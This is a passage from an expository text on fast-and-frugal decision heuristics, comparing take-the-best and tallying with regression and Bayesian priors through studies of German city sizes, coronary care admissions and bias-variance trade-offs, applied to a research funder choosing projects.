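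Which funder is more likely to be right depends on how the cues are related. If they are independent, their odds multiply. The odds for A from its one cue are 65/35, or 1.86. The odds for B from its three cues are 62/38 × 60/40 × 58/42, or about 3.4, so B has about a 65 per cent chance of being the better project. But perhaps large samples, analysis plans and experience all come from belonging to a big laboratory. Counting all three would then be almost like counting one cue three times. The combined odds for B would be little more than the 1.63 from the large sample alone, and A would be slightly more likely to be the better project.

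Take-the-best also does well when the importance of the cues falls off steeply. If four cues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the last three add up to 7 and cannot outweigh the first, so take-the-best gives the same answer as adding up the weights. Todd and Gigerenzer call such an environment noncompensatory.

### Guessing which German city is larger

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rules on pairs of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The task was to pick the city with more people. There were nine cues, such as whether the city had a football team in the top division (validity 87 per cent), an intercity train station (78) or a university (71). Being the national capital had a validity of 100 per cent but distinguished the cities in only 2 per cent of pairs, because only one city is the capital. In general, the more valid cues were useful in fewer pairs.

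Gigerenzer and Goldstein answered the questions with simulated people, who recognised anywhere from none of the cities to all 83 and knew between 0 and 100 per cent of the facts about the cities they recognised. They simulated 500 people for each combination, and each judged all 3,403 possible pairs. To make recognition realistic, they asked 26 students in Chicago which of the cities they had heard of. When a student recognised only one city in a pair, it was the larger one about 80 per cent of the time, so Gigerenzer and Goldstein made the simulated people's recognition right equally often.

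They had asked colleagues in statistics and economics to suggest methods that would beat take-the-best, and they tested five of these, all of which use every available cue. They also tested two rules even simpler than take-the-best: minimalist, which takes cues in random order, and take-the-last, which starts with the cue that settled the previous question.

| Method | Correct, averaged over levels of knowledge | Correct, when people knew every fact about the cities they recognised |
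|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Tallying, weighted by validity | 65.8% | 69.3% |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Tallying | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Weighted sum, subtracting for missing features | 62.3% | 62.5% |
| Unweighted sum, subtracting for missing features | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Minimalist | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Take The Last | 64.5% | 67.5% |

Take-the-best used an average of 5.9 pieces of information per question, while the five competitors used all 20. Gigerenzer and Goldstein declared it the winner because it was as accurate as any of them and faster.

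The two methods that subtract for missing features did badly because most cities have few of the nine features, so a city that a person knew well could score lower than one the person had never heard of. When these methods had to choose recognised cities first, the difference between them and the other methods disappeared. Recognition also accounted for most of the other methods' accuracy above chance. Averaged over all levels of recognition, exactly one city is familiar in a third of the pairs. Getting 80 per cent of those right and guessing the rest gives 60 per cent, so the nine features added only about six points.

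The same arithmetic explains why people who knew less sometimes scored higher. Someone who recognises half the cities and knows nothing else about them can use recognition in about half the pairs and must guess in the rest, which gives 65 per cent right overall (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50), compared with 50 per cent for someone who recognises every city and so can only guess.

This comparison tested how well the methods fit known data. The researchers calculated both the regression weights and the validities that set the order of cues for take-the-best from the populations of the same 83 cities they then used for scoring, so the results could not show whether any method overfits. The group's later comparisons, on 20 data sets, did include new cases. By 2009 Gigerenzer and Brighton were making the bolder claim, in *Homo Heuristicus*, that using less information can improve accuracy, which a tie on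 cases already used for fitting cannot support.

The order of the questions also affected the results. In an early run, the researchers paired the largest city with all the others, then the next largest, and so on. Take The Last beat the other methods by about 10 points, because the cue that had just picked out a large city usually picked it out again, so the researchers shuffled the pairs.

### A tree for the coronary care unit

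The group's favourite medical example concerns patients in hospital with a suspected heart attack, whom doctors must place either in the coronary care unit or in an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. The tree has three questions:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, a part of the trace that often shifts when the heart is short of blood? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit.
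2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If not, use an ordinary bed.
3. Is any one of a few other signs present, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit. If not, use an ordinary bed.

Neth and Gigerenzer list this tree among those that researchers have designed to improve expert decisions, but the doctors in the study it comes from were never given it. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (Green and Mehr, 1997) instead tested whether a pocket card would help junior doctors at a 100-bed rural hospital. The card listed 54 probabilities of acute heart disease, from 4 to 90 per cent, calculated by a statistical formula from seven signs. The doctors had the card only in some weeks.

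The card made no difference. Doctors sent 57 per cent of patients to the unit in weeks with it and 53 per cent in weeks without. They had sent 90 per cent in 1984 and 1985, but the figure had already fallen to 56 per cent in the six months before the trial, after Lee Green described the formula at a staff conference. The doctors had also become more accurate. In 1984 and 1985, at least 73 of the 84 patients without a heart attack had gone to the unit. In the trial year, 35 of 74 such patients did, and 13 of the 15 patients who had heart attacks were in the unit.

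Green and Mehr suspected that the doctors had learned which signs to look at and no longer needed the probabilities. When interviewed months later, the doctors remembered the signs but not the probabilities. To show that this explanation was possible, Green and Mehr made up two rules. One was a version of take-the-best equivalent to the tree above, and the other was a tally that sent a patient to the unit if more than two of the signs were present. Both did about as well as the formula and the doctors.

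The study therefore provides some evidence that a few well-chosen signs can match a formula, but very little about the tree itself. Green and Mehr thought of the tree after seeing the results, and it performed only as well as tallying, which gives no reason to prefer it. The whole study included only 59 heart attacks among 292 patients, and catching 13 heart attacks out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 62 and 96 per cent. Green and Mehr acknowledged that they could not rule out other causes of the improvement, such as doctors knowing that colleagues might comment on their decisions. Hagen (1997) gave much of the credit to the regular feedback the doctors had received, in an editorial in the same issue, *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*.

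### How the exits trade misses against false alarms

Every question in a fast-and-frugal tree has one exit, except the last, which has two. For each earlier question, the designer chooses whether "yes" or "no" leads to the exit, so three questions in a fixed order allow four possible trees. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are having a heart attack, that each of three signs is present in 80 per cent of these patients and 30 per cent of the others, and that the signs are independent within each group.

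| Exit at question 1 | Exit at question 2 | Who goes to the unit | Heart attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes: unit | Yes: unit | Anyone with at least one sign | 2 | 526 |
| Yes: unit | No: ordinary bed | Anyone with the first sign, or both the others | 14 | 290 |
| No: ordinary bed | Yes: unit | Anyone with the first sign and at least one other | 46 | 122 |
| No: ordinary bed | No: ordinary bed | Only those with all three signs | 98 | 22 |

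The coronary care tree uses the exits in the second row. Using those in the third row instead would avoid 168 false alarms but miss 32 more heart attacks, which makes sense only if missing a heart attack is less than about five times as bad as admitting a patient to the unit unnecessarily. So the designer has to decide how bad each error is, even though the tree contains no explicit weights.

For a funder, a miss is a good project rejected and a false alarm is a bad project funded. A funder that can support only 20 of 200 applications needs a tree with exits that reject early, so it will miss many good projects. It also cannot set the number of grants in advance, because a tree sorts applications into two classes without ranking them. The tree might approve 35 applications or only 8.

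### Whether people use these rules

The group's claim that people use simple rules has proved harder to defend than its claim that such rules can be accurate. Its best evidence was for the recognition heuristic. When participants recognised only one of two cities, they chose it as the larger in at least 90 per cent of cases. Even after learning facts suggesting that some of the cities they recognised were small, they chose in line with the heuristic 92 per cent of the time.

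Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge that agreement with a rule does not prove that people used it. If the recognised city is larger in 80 per cent of pairs, someone who knows every population will choose it 80 per cent of the time without using the heuristic. The psychologist Benjamin Hilbig pressed this objection, and in 2010 he, Edgar Erdfelder and Rüdiger Pohl published a statistical model to separate choices based on recognition alone from choices that merely agreed with the heuristic. They estimated that people relied on recognition alone much less often than they chose the recognised option.

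Take-the-best did worse in tests of whether people use it. In 2003, the psychologist Ben Newell and colleagues reported experiments in which participants bought information one cue at a time, which showed what they looked at as well as what they chose. Only a third of participants followed the search, stopping and decision rules of take-the-best throughout, and many bought more information than it requires. In 2000, Arndt Bröder had already rejected the idea that everybody uses take-the-best, although he found that more people did so when information cost money.

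Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch questioned the design of the experiments in 2008. Researchers often hide each cue in a box on a screen, and participants must open the boxes one by one. When Glöckner and Betsch showed all the cues at once, participants very quickly made choices that fitted a weighted sum of the cues. They concluded that people can combine many cues automatically, and that the boxes had forced participants to search in steps.

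Defenders of take-the-best can reply that it was never meant for this situation. Gigerenzer and Goldstein had limited their theory to judgements in which people recall the facts from memory, as opposed to those in which an experimenter supplies them. Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer supported this distinction in 2003. Their participants memorised the features of suspects in an invented murder case, and were more likely to use take-the-best when they had to recall the features than when they could see them. A panel member with the application on the desk is in the situation that Glöckner and Betsch studied, but one who is recalling 30 applications in a meeting is closer to the situation in which people do seem to use one cue.

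Todd and Gigerenzer concede that many participants seemed to use more complex strategies. A toolbox theory allows for this, since different people may pick different tools. But if looking at one cue counts as using take-the-best and looking at six counts as using another tool, almost any behaviour fits the theory. Gigerenzer had made the same objection to representativeness. His rules are more precise, so each can be tested, but no one can test the toolbox theory as a whole until someone specifies which rule people will use and when.

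### Choosing a rule and ordering the cues

Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed in 2006 that people learn which rule to use from how well each one works. In their experiments, participants who received feedback moved towards whichever worked better, take-the-best or a weighted sum. Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler added in 2011 that memory limits the choice, since people cannot use the recognition heuristic to choose between two cities they recognise, or take-the-best if they remember no cues.

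Newell suggested in 2005 that people may have a single adjustable spanner instead of a toolbox of heuristics. On this account, people collect evidence until it reaches a threshold. Someone with a low threshold stops after one good cue and seems to be using take-the-best, while someone with a high threshold checks everything. The two theories predict much the same behaviour, so they are hard to tell apart. Under either one, people need feedback to learn how much evidence to look at, and funding panels get very little.

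Take-the-best also depends on knowing which cues are most valid. To rank the cues by validity for the German cities, a person would have to check nine cues in 3,403 pairs, which is 30,627 comparisons. This person would also need to know the population of every city, and so would not need a heuristic. Critics have argued that the simplicity of take-the-best is misleading, because the hard work of ranking the cues is done before anyone uses it.

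The group replies that a rough order is enough. The Minimalist, which uses no order at all, was on average only 1.1 points behind the best methods, although the gap reached about four points when people knew everything. People can also learn an order from others. The doctors in Green and Mehr's study made simple judgements using seven signs they had learned from researchers, but the researchers had needed a more complex statistical analysis to select those signs from 57 candidates.

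A funder would have to do the same work with its own records. In the earlier example, the pilot-study cue had a validity of 65 per cent over 100 pairs, with a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. The funder could not be sure that a cue with a measured validity of 60 per cent was really worse. If it has many cues of similar strength and few records, it will do better to count how many favour each option than to rely on their order of validity.

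### The group's current position

*Smart heuristics for individuals, teams, and organizations* (Gigerenzer, Reb and Luan, 2022) distinguishes the descriptive study of the toolbox, which identifies the rules that people and organisations rely on, from the prescriptive study of ecological rationality, which specifies the conditions under which a given rule succeeds. The experiments by Newell, Bröder, Hilbig and Glöckner bear only on the descriptive part. A funder could adopt a decision tree that no panel member had ever used unprompted, and would need to know only whether it led to better decisions than the panel's.

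Gigerenzer and colleagues still defend their prescriptive claims. They argue that most organisations face uncertainty rather than calculable risk, and that heuristics make decisions possible in those conditions. They advise managers, "Don't avoid heuristics—learn how to use them." In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) objects to the heuristics-and-biases programme for treating the consistency axioms and Bayesian updating as universal norms for individual decisions.

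A funder could check whether a heuristic rejects good projects by funding a few of the rejected ones, ideally chosen at random, and seeing whether their findings hold up.

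## The view that heuristics approximate full statistical inference

Many Bayesians find it puzzling that the rules in the toolbox could ever help by ignoring information their user already has. Suppose a funder is about to choose project A over project B because of A's pilot study, and then learns for free how large both planned samples are. It can still ignore the sample sizes and choose A, so learning them cannot force it into a worse decision. It will switch only if it now thinks B is more likely to succeed. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, which assumes that the information is free and that the reasoner measures the gain by its own probabilities. If those probabilities are badly wrong, a new cue can still mislead the reasoner.

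On this view, a heuristic can beat a method that uses all the information only if that method uses the information badly. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) make this argument about regression in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. Ordinary regression makes no prior assumption about how much each cue matters, so with a small set of past cases it fits chance variation as well as real patterns. Tallying assumes that all cues matter equally, regardless of the data, and this may be close to the truth. A reasoner who held the same assumption less rigidly and adjusted it to the data should do better than either method.

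On this view, a heuristic can approximate statistical inference without people calculating probabilities in their heads. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, compare a heuristic to a bird's wing. The wing's shape is close to the one an aerodynamic calculation would give, and the calculation helps to explain the shape, but the bird does not calculate anything. Gigerenzer and Goldstein had presented take-the-best as a rule that succeeds without following the classical norms of rationality. Chater and colleagues reply that a rule can approximate the results of those norms without following them, and that the norms explain why it succeeds.

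### How a strong prior turns regression into tallying

A prior is what a reasoner believes before seeing the data. Parpart and colleagues start from ridge regression, a standard method that chooses the cue weights that minimise

(squared errors on past cases) + θ × (sum of the squared weights).

If θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights towards zero. Bayesian regression gives the same estimates if the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance η², and θ = σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the errors. A smaller η makes the prior narrower and therefore stronger.

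Parpart and colleagues then assume, as Dawes did, that the reasoner knows whether each cue counts for or against an option. This removes the half of each weight's bell curve with the wrong sign. As the prior gets stronger, the data barely affect the weights, so each one settles near the average of its half-curve, about 0.8η. The weights become tiny but equal. Since only their relative size affects a choice between two options, the regression now makes the same choices as tallying.

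Suppose a funder has two unrelated cues, each of which distinguished 100 pairs of old projects. The first was right in 65 pairs and the second in 55. With σ² set to 1, as in the paper's simulations, the formula gives these results:

| Strength of the prior (1/η²) | Weight of the first cue divided by weight of the second |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 |
| 300 | 1.6 |
| 9,900 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.01 |

The better cue outweighs two weaker cues in the first row, but two weaker cues outweigh the better one in the second.

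Take-the-best needs a different model because it uses each cue's validity but ignores how the cues overlap. Parpart and colleagues copy the outcome once for each cue. Each copy gives a direct weight to its own cue and cross-weights to the others, and the prior shrinks only the cross-weights. With no prior, every copy gives the ordinary regression answer. With an extremely strong prior, the cross-weights vanish and each copy depends only on its own cue, with a weight of 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. A cue with 65 per cent validity gets a weight of 0.30. The model then chooses the option favoured by the copy with the largest output. If the options tie on the most valid cue, that copy's output is zero and the next most valid cue decides, as in take-the-best. If the model instead counts how many copies favour each option, the result is tallying.

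The derivation of tallying is more convincing than that of take-the-best, because the prior alone produces the heuristic. In the second model, the prior only removes the overlap between cues, and obtaining take-the-best requires the separate assumption that the decision follows the single largest output. Parpart and colleagues also acknowledge that the second model is misspecified, because it treats one outcome as if it were several.

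### Where accuracy peaked

They tested both models on 20 data sets that Gigerenzer's group had used to demonstrate its heuristics. The data covered subjects from house prices to how long mammals sleep. The models learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and predicted the remaining ones. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each of about 20 strengths of prior.

The first model was most accurate with a prior between the extremes of regression and tallying in all 20 data sets, whatever the number of training comparisons. Regression beat tallying when both had the correct direction of each cue, a less favourable result for tallying than in earlier comparisons. The second model had to learn the directions, and the heuristics regained their advantage over regression when training data were scarce. With 10 or 20 training comparisons, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 data sets and take-the-best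 beat it in 18. But an intermediate prior was more accurate still, in all 20 data sets with the counting rule and usually with the largest-output rule.

Gigerenzer's group was right that a simple rule often beats regression on small samples, and Parpart and colleagues have good evidence that something between the two often beats both. Parpart's group claims in the abstract that it is "never optimal to discard information", but says more cautiously in the discussion that doing so is rarely, if ever, optimal. A funder with the records in the table might do best to give a pilot study somewhat more weight than an ordinary cue, but less than the old grants suggest.

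Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with more general learning methods at judging which of two cities is larger. The other methods included connectionist networks, which adjust many small weights; exemplar models, which judge a new case by its similarity to remembered ones; and decision trees. Take-the-best performed well, but not noticeably better than the others. Chater and colleagues concluded that its accuracy is not a strong reason to think people use it, because several different mental processes could do equally well.

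### When thinking has a cost

Good's proof applies only to free information, but people spend time and effort to get theirs. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose to explain the mind as making the best use of limited time and computing power. They borrow their standard from artificial intelligence research, which calls a program "bounded-optimal" if no other program that the same machine could run would do better. Unlike maximising expected utility, this standard is always attainable, because it compares only programs the machine can run.

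Suppose choosing the better of two projects is worth $10,000 more to a funder than choosing the worse one. The funder can check three independent cues, with validities of 65, 62 and 60 per cent, and each cue favours one of the projects. Using the first cue alone, the funder is right 65 per cent of the time. Adding only the second cue cannot change the choice, because it is weaker than the first. But if the second and third cues both favour the other project, together they outweigh the first. Using all three raises accuracy to 68.1 per cent, which is worth about $314. The funder needs the third cue only when the second disagrees with the first, which happens 46 per cent of the time. So it should stop after one cue if checking each further one costs more than about $215.

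Lieder and Griffiths see this as a way to make Simon's idea of bounded rationality precise. Like Gigerenzer, they find the tradition of Tversky and Kahneman too vague, because it often refers to mental limits without specifying them. In a resource-rational analysis, researchers specify the task and the limits, derive the best strategy within those limits, and compare it with what people do. In 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues explained anchoring this way, proposing that people stop adjusting their first guess when the gain in accuracy is no longer worth the extra time.

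Todd and Gigerenzer objected that working out when to stop can be harder than solving the original problem. But evolution or experience could have produced a good stopping point without anyone calculating it, just as evolution produced the bird's wing. A harder problem is that researchers who use people's behaviour to estimate how much effort thinking takes can make almost any shortcut look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths therefore want independent evidence about the mind's limits to constrain the models. Some errors are also hard to explain as the result of limited effort. When people lift two boxes of equal weight but different sizes, they usually feel that the smaller one is heavier, although they expected it to be lighter. Limited effort might explain why they relied too much on their expectation, but not why their judgement went the opposite way.

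If heuristics are useful because they save mental effort, a funder has less reason to use one when a computer combines the cues, but still has a strong reason when it must pay experts to assess each cue.

### Uncertainty about one's own evidence

Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, argues that stopping early can be best even when computation uses no resources. The argument uses active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which an agent acts to minimise expected free energy. This quantity falls when the agent expects outcomes it prefers and when it learns about the world. Bogdan adds uncertainty about how reliable the agent's own evidence is. Each new cue then teaches the agent about the world but also shifts its belief about its own reliability, which Bogdan treats as a penalty.

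Each additional cue helps less than the one before, but using it still has a downside. When the agent is unsure enough about its reliability, it should therefore use the most valid cues first and stop before using them all. In one simulation with 30 cues, the best number to use fell from 30 to 5 as the variance of the agent's belief about its reliability rose from 0.05 to 2.

Stopping after five cues is still not take-the-best. Bogdan proves that the two always make the same choice if each cue's log-odds, the logarithm of v/(1 − v), is larger than the sum of the log-odds of all the weaker cues. This is the noncompensatory environment again, where an ordinary Bayesian who adds up every cue also makes the same choice, so the match does not depend on uncertainty about reliability. The funder's four cues from the earlier example do not meet the condition, because the first has log-odds of 0.62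 and the other three add up to 1.22.

The argument for stopping early also depends on treating a change in the agent's belief about its own reliability as a loss. Bogdan says the result would disappear if the agent maximised expected utility instead. A funder wants good projects and has no reason to mind learning how reliable its cues are, so the free-information argument still applies to it.

Bogdan tested the theory on language models by treating each step of a model's written reasoning as a cue. Seven models answered 45 questions five times under each of five instructions, which ranged from answering directly to reasoning in about 15 steps, for a total of 7,875 responses. Fourteen questions had definite answers, such as a multiplication problem. For the other 31, which were forecasts without precedent, questions about invented things and strategic dilemmas, only "cannot be determined"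 counted as correct.

On the uncertain questions, the models gave that answer 77.1 per cent of the time when they answered directly, and between 62.1 and 66.5 per cent when told to reason. The average drop was 12.7 points, compared with 1.7 points on the questions with definite answers. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences between models and questions, Bogdan estimated the drop on the uncertain questions at 17.3 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 7.7 to 25.5. The result passed the threshold Bogdan had set before collecting the data. When Bogdan also let the effect of reasoning vary from question to question, the probability that reasoning hurt more on the uncertain questions fell to 93.5 per cent, just short of the 95 per cent required in the main test.

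The effect was clear in three models of the Qwen family, smaller and uncertain in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, inconclusive in Mistral, and reversed in phi3.5, the smallest model. Unlike many newer models, none of the seven was specially trained to reason at length. Most of the drop, 10.6 points, came with the instruction to reason in three steps or fewer. If a step of reasoning is like a cue, this result fits poorly with the idea that the first few cues help and only later ones do harm.

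The experiment shows that instructions to reason can make some language models commit to answers when they should not. It is weak evidence about human judgement, and weaker evidence about heuristics. Bogdan tested no people, and a person who looks at another cue gets new information, whereas a model that writes another step has only the same question to work with. Take-the-best also never answers "cannot be determined", so it would have scored zero on the uncertain questions. A funding panel cannot give that answer either, since it has to choose something. Not every Bayesian would accept the scoring either. A forecaster asked whether experiments will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035, one of Bogdan's sample questions, might reasonably say "probably not".

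### Nobody knows which prior to use

Proponents of fast-and-frugal heuristics can accept Parpart's mathematics and still reject the conclusion. The Bayesian guarantee holds only if the model and its prior are right, and under uncertainty nobody knows whether they are. Parpart and colleagues tried about 20 strengths of prior and scored each on the test cases. Their results show that some strength predicted better than the heuristic, but a person choosing one in advance could have picked one that predicted worse. They also took the direction of each cue in the first model from the full data set, including the cases the model then had to predict.

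A more general argument underlies this reply. *Cognitive success*, a philosophical paper on how to justify systems of reasoning, points out that no method of predicting new cases from old ones is best in every environment. The idea goes back to David Hume, and machine learning researchers have since proved versions of it. Methods that are guaranteed to work in the infinitely long run may not help someone who has to decide soon. The paper presents this as the natural reason for studying methods adapted to particular environments, as Gigerenzer's group does.

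This is a good reason to doubt any single prior, but not a reason to prefer heuristics. By Parpart's proof, someone who uses tallying because the right prior is unknown has adopted the most rigid prior available, which no evidence can change. A Bayesian can instead spread belief over several strengths of prior and update it on the data. That also requires a starting assumption, but a mistake in it does less harm because the data can correct it. The best strength in the second model was also roughly the same for 10 comparisons as for 115, so a funder that had found a good setting for one kind of grant could reuse it with fewer records.

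*Robust priors for regularized regression* (2022) turns the idea into a practical method. It first fits tallying or take-the-best to past cases, then runs a regression that pulls its weights towards the heuristic's weights instead of towards zero. A funder could start by weighting every cue equally, then adjust the weights using its records. It would still have to decide how far to adjust them, and 20 old grants are too few to determine that.

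## When simple rules predict better than complex models

Whether a funder should estimate a weight for each cue or just count the cues depends largely on how many past cases it has, how noisy they are and how long they stay relevant. Statisticians explain this by dividing a model's prediction error into bias, variance and noise.

### Bias, variance and noise

Imagine that many funders each draw their own sample of past projects from the same population. They all fit the same kind of model to their samples and use it to predict how one new project will turn out. Their predictions differ because their samples differ. Let y be the actual outcome, f the best prediction that anyone could make from the available cues, p one funder's prediction, and p̄ the average prediction of all the funders. One funder's error is then

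y − p = (y − f) + (f − p̄) + (p̄ − p).

The term y − f is noise, the part of the outcome that no model could predict from these cues. The term f − p̄ is bias, the distance between the best prediction and what this kind of model predicts on average. The term p̄ − p is the amount by which one funder's prediction differs from the average because of the sample it happened to draw. When we square the whole error and average it over outcomes and funders, the products of different terms come to zero, because the luck of the new project is unrelated to the old samples and the funders' deviations from their own average cancel out. This leaves

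average squared error = noise + bias² + variance,

where variance is the average of (p̄ − p)². Kahneman and colleagues used "noise" for disagreement between judges, which in this formula would count as variance.

Simple rules tend to have more bias because they cannot represent every pattern, while flexible models tend to have more variance because they bend to fit whatever sample they get. In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrated this with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They drew random samples of 30 days and fitted polynomials, which are curves that can bend more often as their degree rises. Higher-degree curves fit the sampled days more closely, but a curve of degree 4 best predicted days outside the sample.

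They then invented a place where the true temperature pattern was a curve of degree 3. A curve of degree 10 can reproduce that pattern exactly, so it has no bias. A curve of degree 2 is biased, but it made better predictions from 30 noisy observations because it had much less variance.

### A worked example with five cues

Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of five cues plus noise with a variance of 1. The cues are uncorrelated and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their true weights are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A funder with n past cases can either estimate all five weights by regression or give every cue the same weight.

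The regression has no bias, because the true pattern is a weighted sum. Its only avoidable error comes from estimating the weights. With k cues, the expected squared error of each weight is the noise variance divided by n − k − 1, which here is 1/(n − 6). The cues are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, so the five errors add up to 5/(n − 6).

Equal weighting needs only one estimate, the common weight. The best common weight is 0.3, the average of the true weights, which differ from it by 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The squares of these differences add up to 0.10, which is a bias that more data cannot remove. The part of the pattern that the rule misses acts as extra noise, raising the noise variance to 1.1, so estimating the common weight adds 1.1/(n − 2), for a total of 0.10 + 1.1/(n − 2).

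| Past cases | Avoidable error, regression | Avoidable error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 46 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.101 |

Regression predicts better than equal weighting only with more than 46 cases. Ignoring the cues and predicting the average for every project would give an avoidable error of 0.55. A regression on ten cases does worse than that, and it takes 16 cases for regression to do better.

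If the funder is choosing between two projects, it needs to know only whether each cue counts for or against a project, because the size of the common weight does not matter. It would pick the project with the better outcome 70.3 per cent of the time with the true weights and 68.1 per cent with equal weights. Equal weighting therefore lowers its accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

The break-even point of 46 cases depends on the details of the example:

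| Change to the example | Cases at which regression draws level |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Noise variance of 4 instead of 1 | 166 |
| Every pair of cues correlated at 0.5 | 86 |
| Ten cues, with each of the five weights used twice | 56 |
| Weights of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 | 14 |

More noise makes the weights harder to estimate but doesn't change the bias of equal weighting. Correlated cues carry overlapping information, so errors in their weights do less harm. Very unequal weights raise the bias from 0.10 to 0.48, and regression then quickly matches the accuracy of equal weighting.

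Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth reached similar conclusions in 1975. *Homo Heuristicus* summarises their work as three conditions under which equal weights do well against regression: the cues explain at most half of the variation in the outcome, there are at most ten cases per cue, and the cues are correlated. In the basic example, where the cues explain 35 per cent of the variation, the two methods predict equally well at about nine cases per cue.

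### Tests on new cases

The example assumes that the funder already knows the direction of every cue. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested the rules on real data, where they had to learn from past cases, as regression does. Ten of the 20 data sets came from a textbook on regression, so the researchers had not simply collected examples that suited heuristics. The task was always to say which of two things scored higher, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher drop-out rate. The researchers trained each method on half of the data and scored it on the other half.

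| Method | Cues used per choice | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist (cues in random order) | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Averaged over 20 data sets, regression was the most accurate on known cases but lost nine percentage points on new ones, while take-the-best lost four and finished only three points ahead. Regression's drop was much larger on the school drop-out data. *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, Collins's review of Gigerenzer's popular book, reports that regression fell there from 72 to 54 per cent, barely better than a coin toss, while take-the-best fell from 65 to 60.

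Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with neural networks and other flexible learners, which are more complex than regression. Take-the-best matched or beat them when trained on up to 40 per cent of the German cities, but did worse when trained on more. Brighton objected in 2006 that they had scored the methods on all the cities, including those used for training, which rewards memorising. When Brighton scored the methods only on unseen cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size. Brighton found much the same in most of the 20 data sets.

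Gigerenzer and Brighton traced this advantage to take-the-best ignoring how cues overlap. A "greedy" version ranks the remaining cues again after each step, using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. It fit past cases better than take-the-best but predicted unseen cities worse, about as well as the neural network did. In two artificial environments, variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in error between the two versions.

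In one of those environments, however, the greedy version did better. The cues there were uncorrelated and their validities fell off steeply, a noncompensatory environment of the kind that is supposed to suit take-the-best. Take-the-best had no bias there, but it had more variance than the greedy version. So bias alone does not show whether a rule is ecologically rational.

The three-point lead over regression also disappeared in a larger test. *Learning From Small Samples* (Şimşek and Buckmann, 2015) used 63 data sets with between 13 and 601 objects each. After learning from half of the objects, logistic regression was right in 74.7 per cent of comparisons, decision trees in 74.6, take-the-best in 74.3, a single cue in 73.4, and tallying in 72.5. Both researchers worked at Gigerenzer's centre. They used a form of regression designed for choices between two options and gave it numerical cues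 as numbers, whereas the 1999 study had reduced each cue to "high" or "low". Either change could explain why regression did better.

Tallying was generally the most accurate method when there were only a handful of comparisons to learn from, but the least accurate when the methods had half of the data. The curves crossed much as they do in the worked example. Şimşek and Buckmann also calculated how fast a rule can learn whether a cue counts for or against. If a cue has a validity of 65 per cent and a funder guesses its direction from one past pair, the funder will be right about a new pair 54.5 per cent of the time. This rises to 56.5 per cent with three past pairs and 58 per cent with five. Critics had objected to the number of comparisons needed to rank the cues for the German cities, but a rule can get a good part of the benefit from very few.

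Larger data sets favour regression. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) tested a version of the take-the-best rule that expresses uncertainty as probabilities. It predicted better than logistic regression on three of four data sets. The exception was a large data set on car fuel consumption, where logistic regression was the best method at every training size except the smallest.

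### Why different rules often make the same choice

Most of these differences are only a few points because the methods agree on most pairs. If project A is at least as good as project B on every cue and better on one, A dominates B, and any rule that has the directions of the cues right will choose A, whatever weights it uses.

Cumulative dominance is a weaker condition that depends on the order of the weights but not their size. Suppose a funder ranks its cues in the order pilot study, large sample, fixed analysis plan, experience. Project A has the pilot study and the analysis plan, and project B has the large sample and the experience. As each cue is added in order, the count for A and B goes from 1–0 to 1–1, 2–1 and 2–2. A is never behind, so every set of weights in that order favours A. Take-the-best also chooses A, while tallying gives a tie. In the earlier example, where A had only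 the pilot study and B had the other three cues, A falls behind at the third cue, and the rules can disagree.

Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, measured how common these conditions are in 51 data sets. When each cue was reduced to high or low, one option dominated the other or the two were equal on every cue in an average of 51 per cent of pairs. The average for cumulative dominance was 87 per cent, so the size of the weights could matter in only about one pair in eight. With numerical cues, the averages were 25 per cent for dominance and 58 per cent for cumulative dominance.

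Noncompensatory weights were rare, and in 32 of the 51 data sets they almost never occurred. Even so, the first cue that distinguished two options usually favoured the same option as the full weighted sum. In the median data set, the two agreed in 96 per cent of pairs with high-or-low cues and 85 per cent with numerical ones. Take-the-best can therefore suit an environment whose weights lack the steep pattern that the theory describes.

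These results show that simple rules often have little bias, but not that a particular heuristic will find the right order of cues, since Şimşek took the cues' directions and order from a fitted linear model. A complex model is also less likely to choose badly when one option dominates, because it too will usually choose that option.

### Investments, customers and flu

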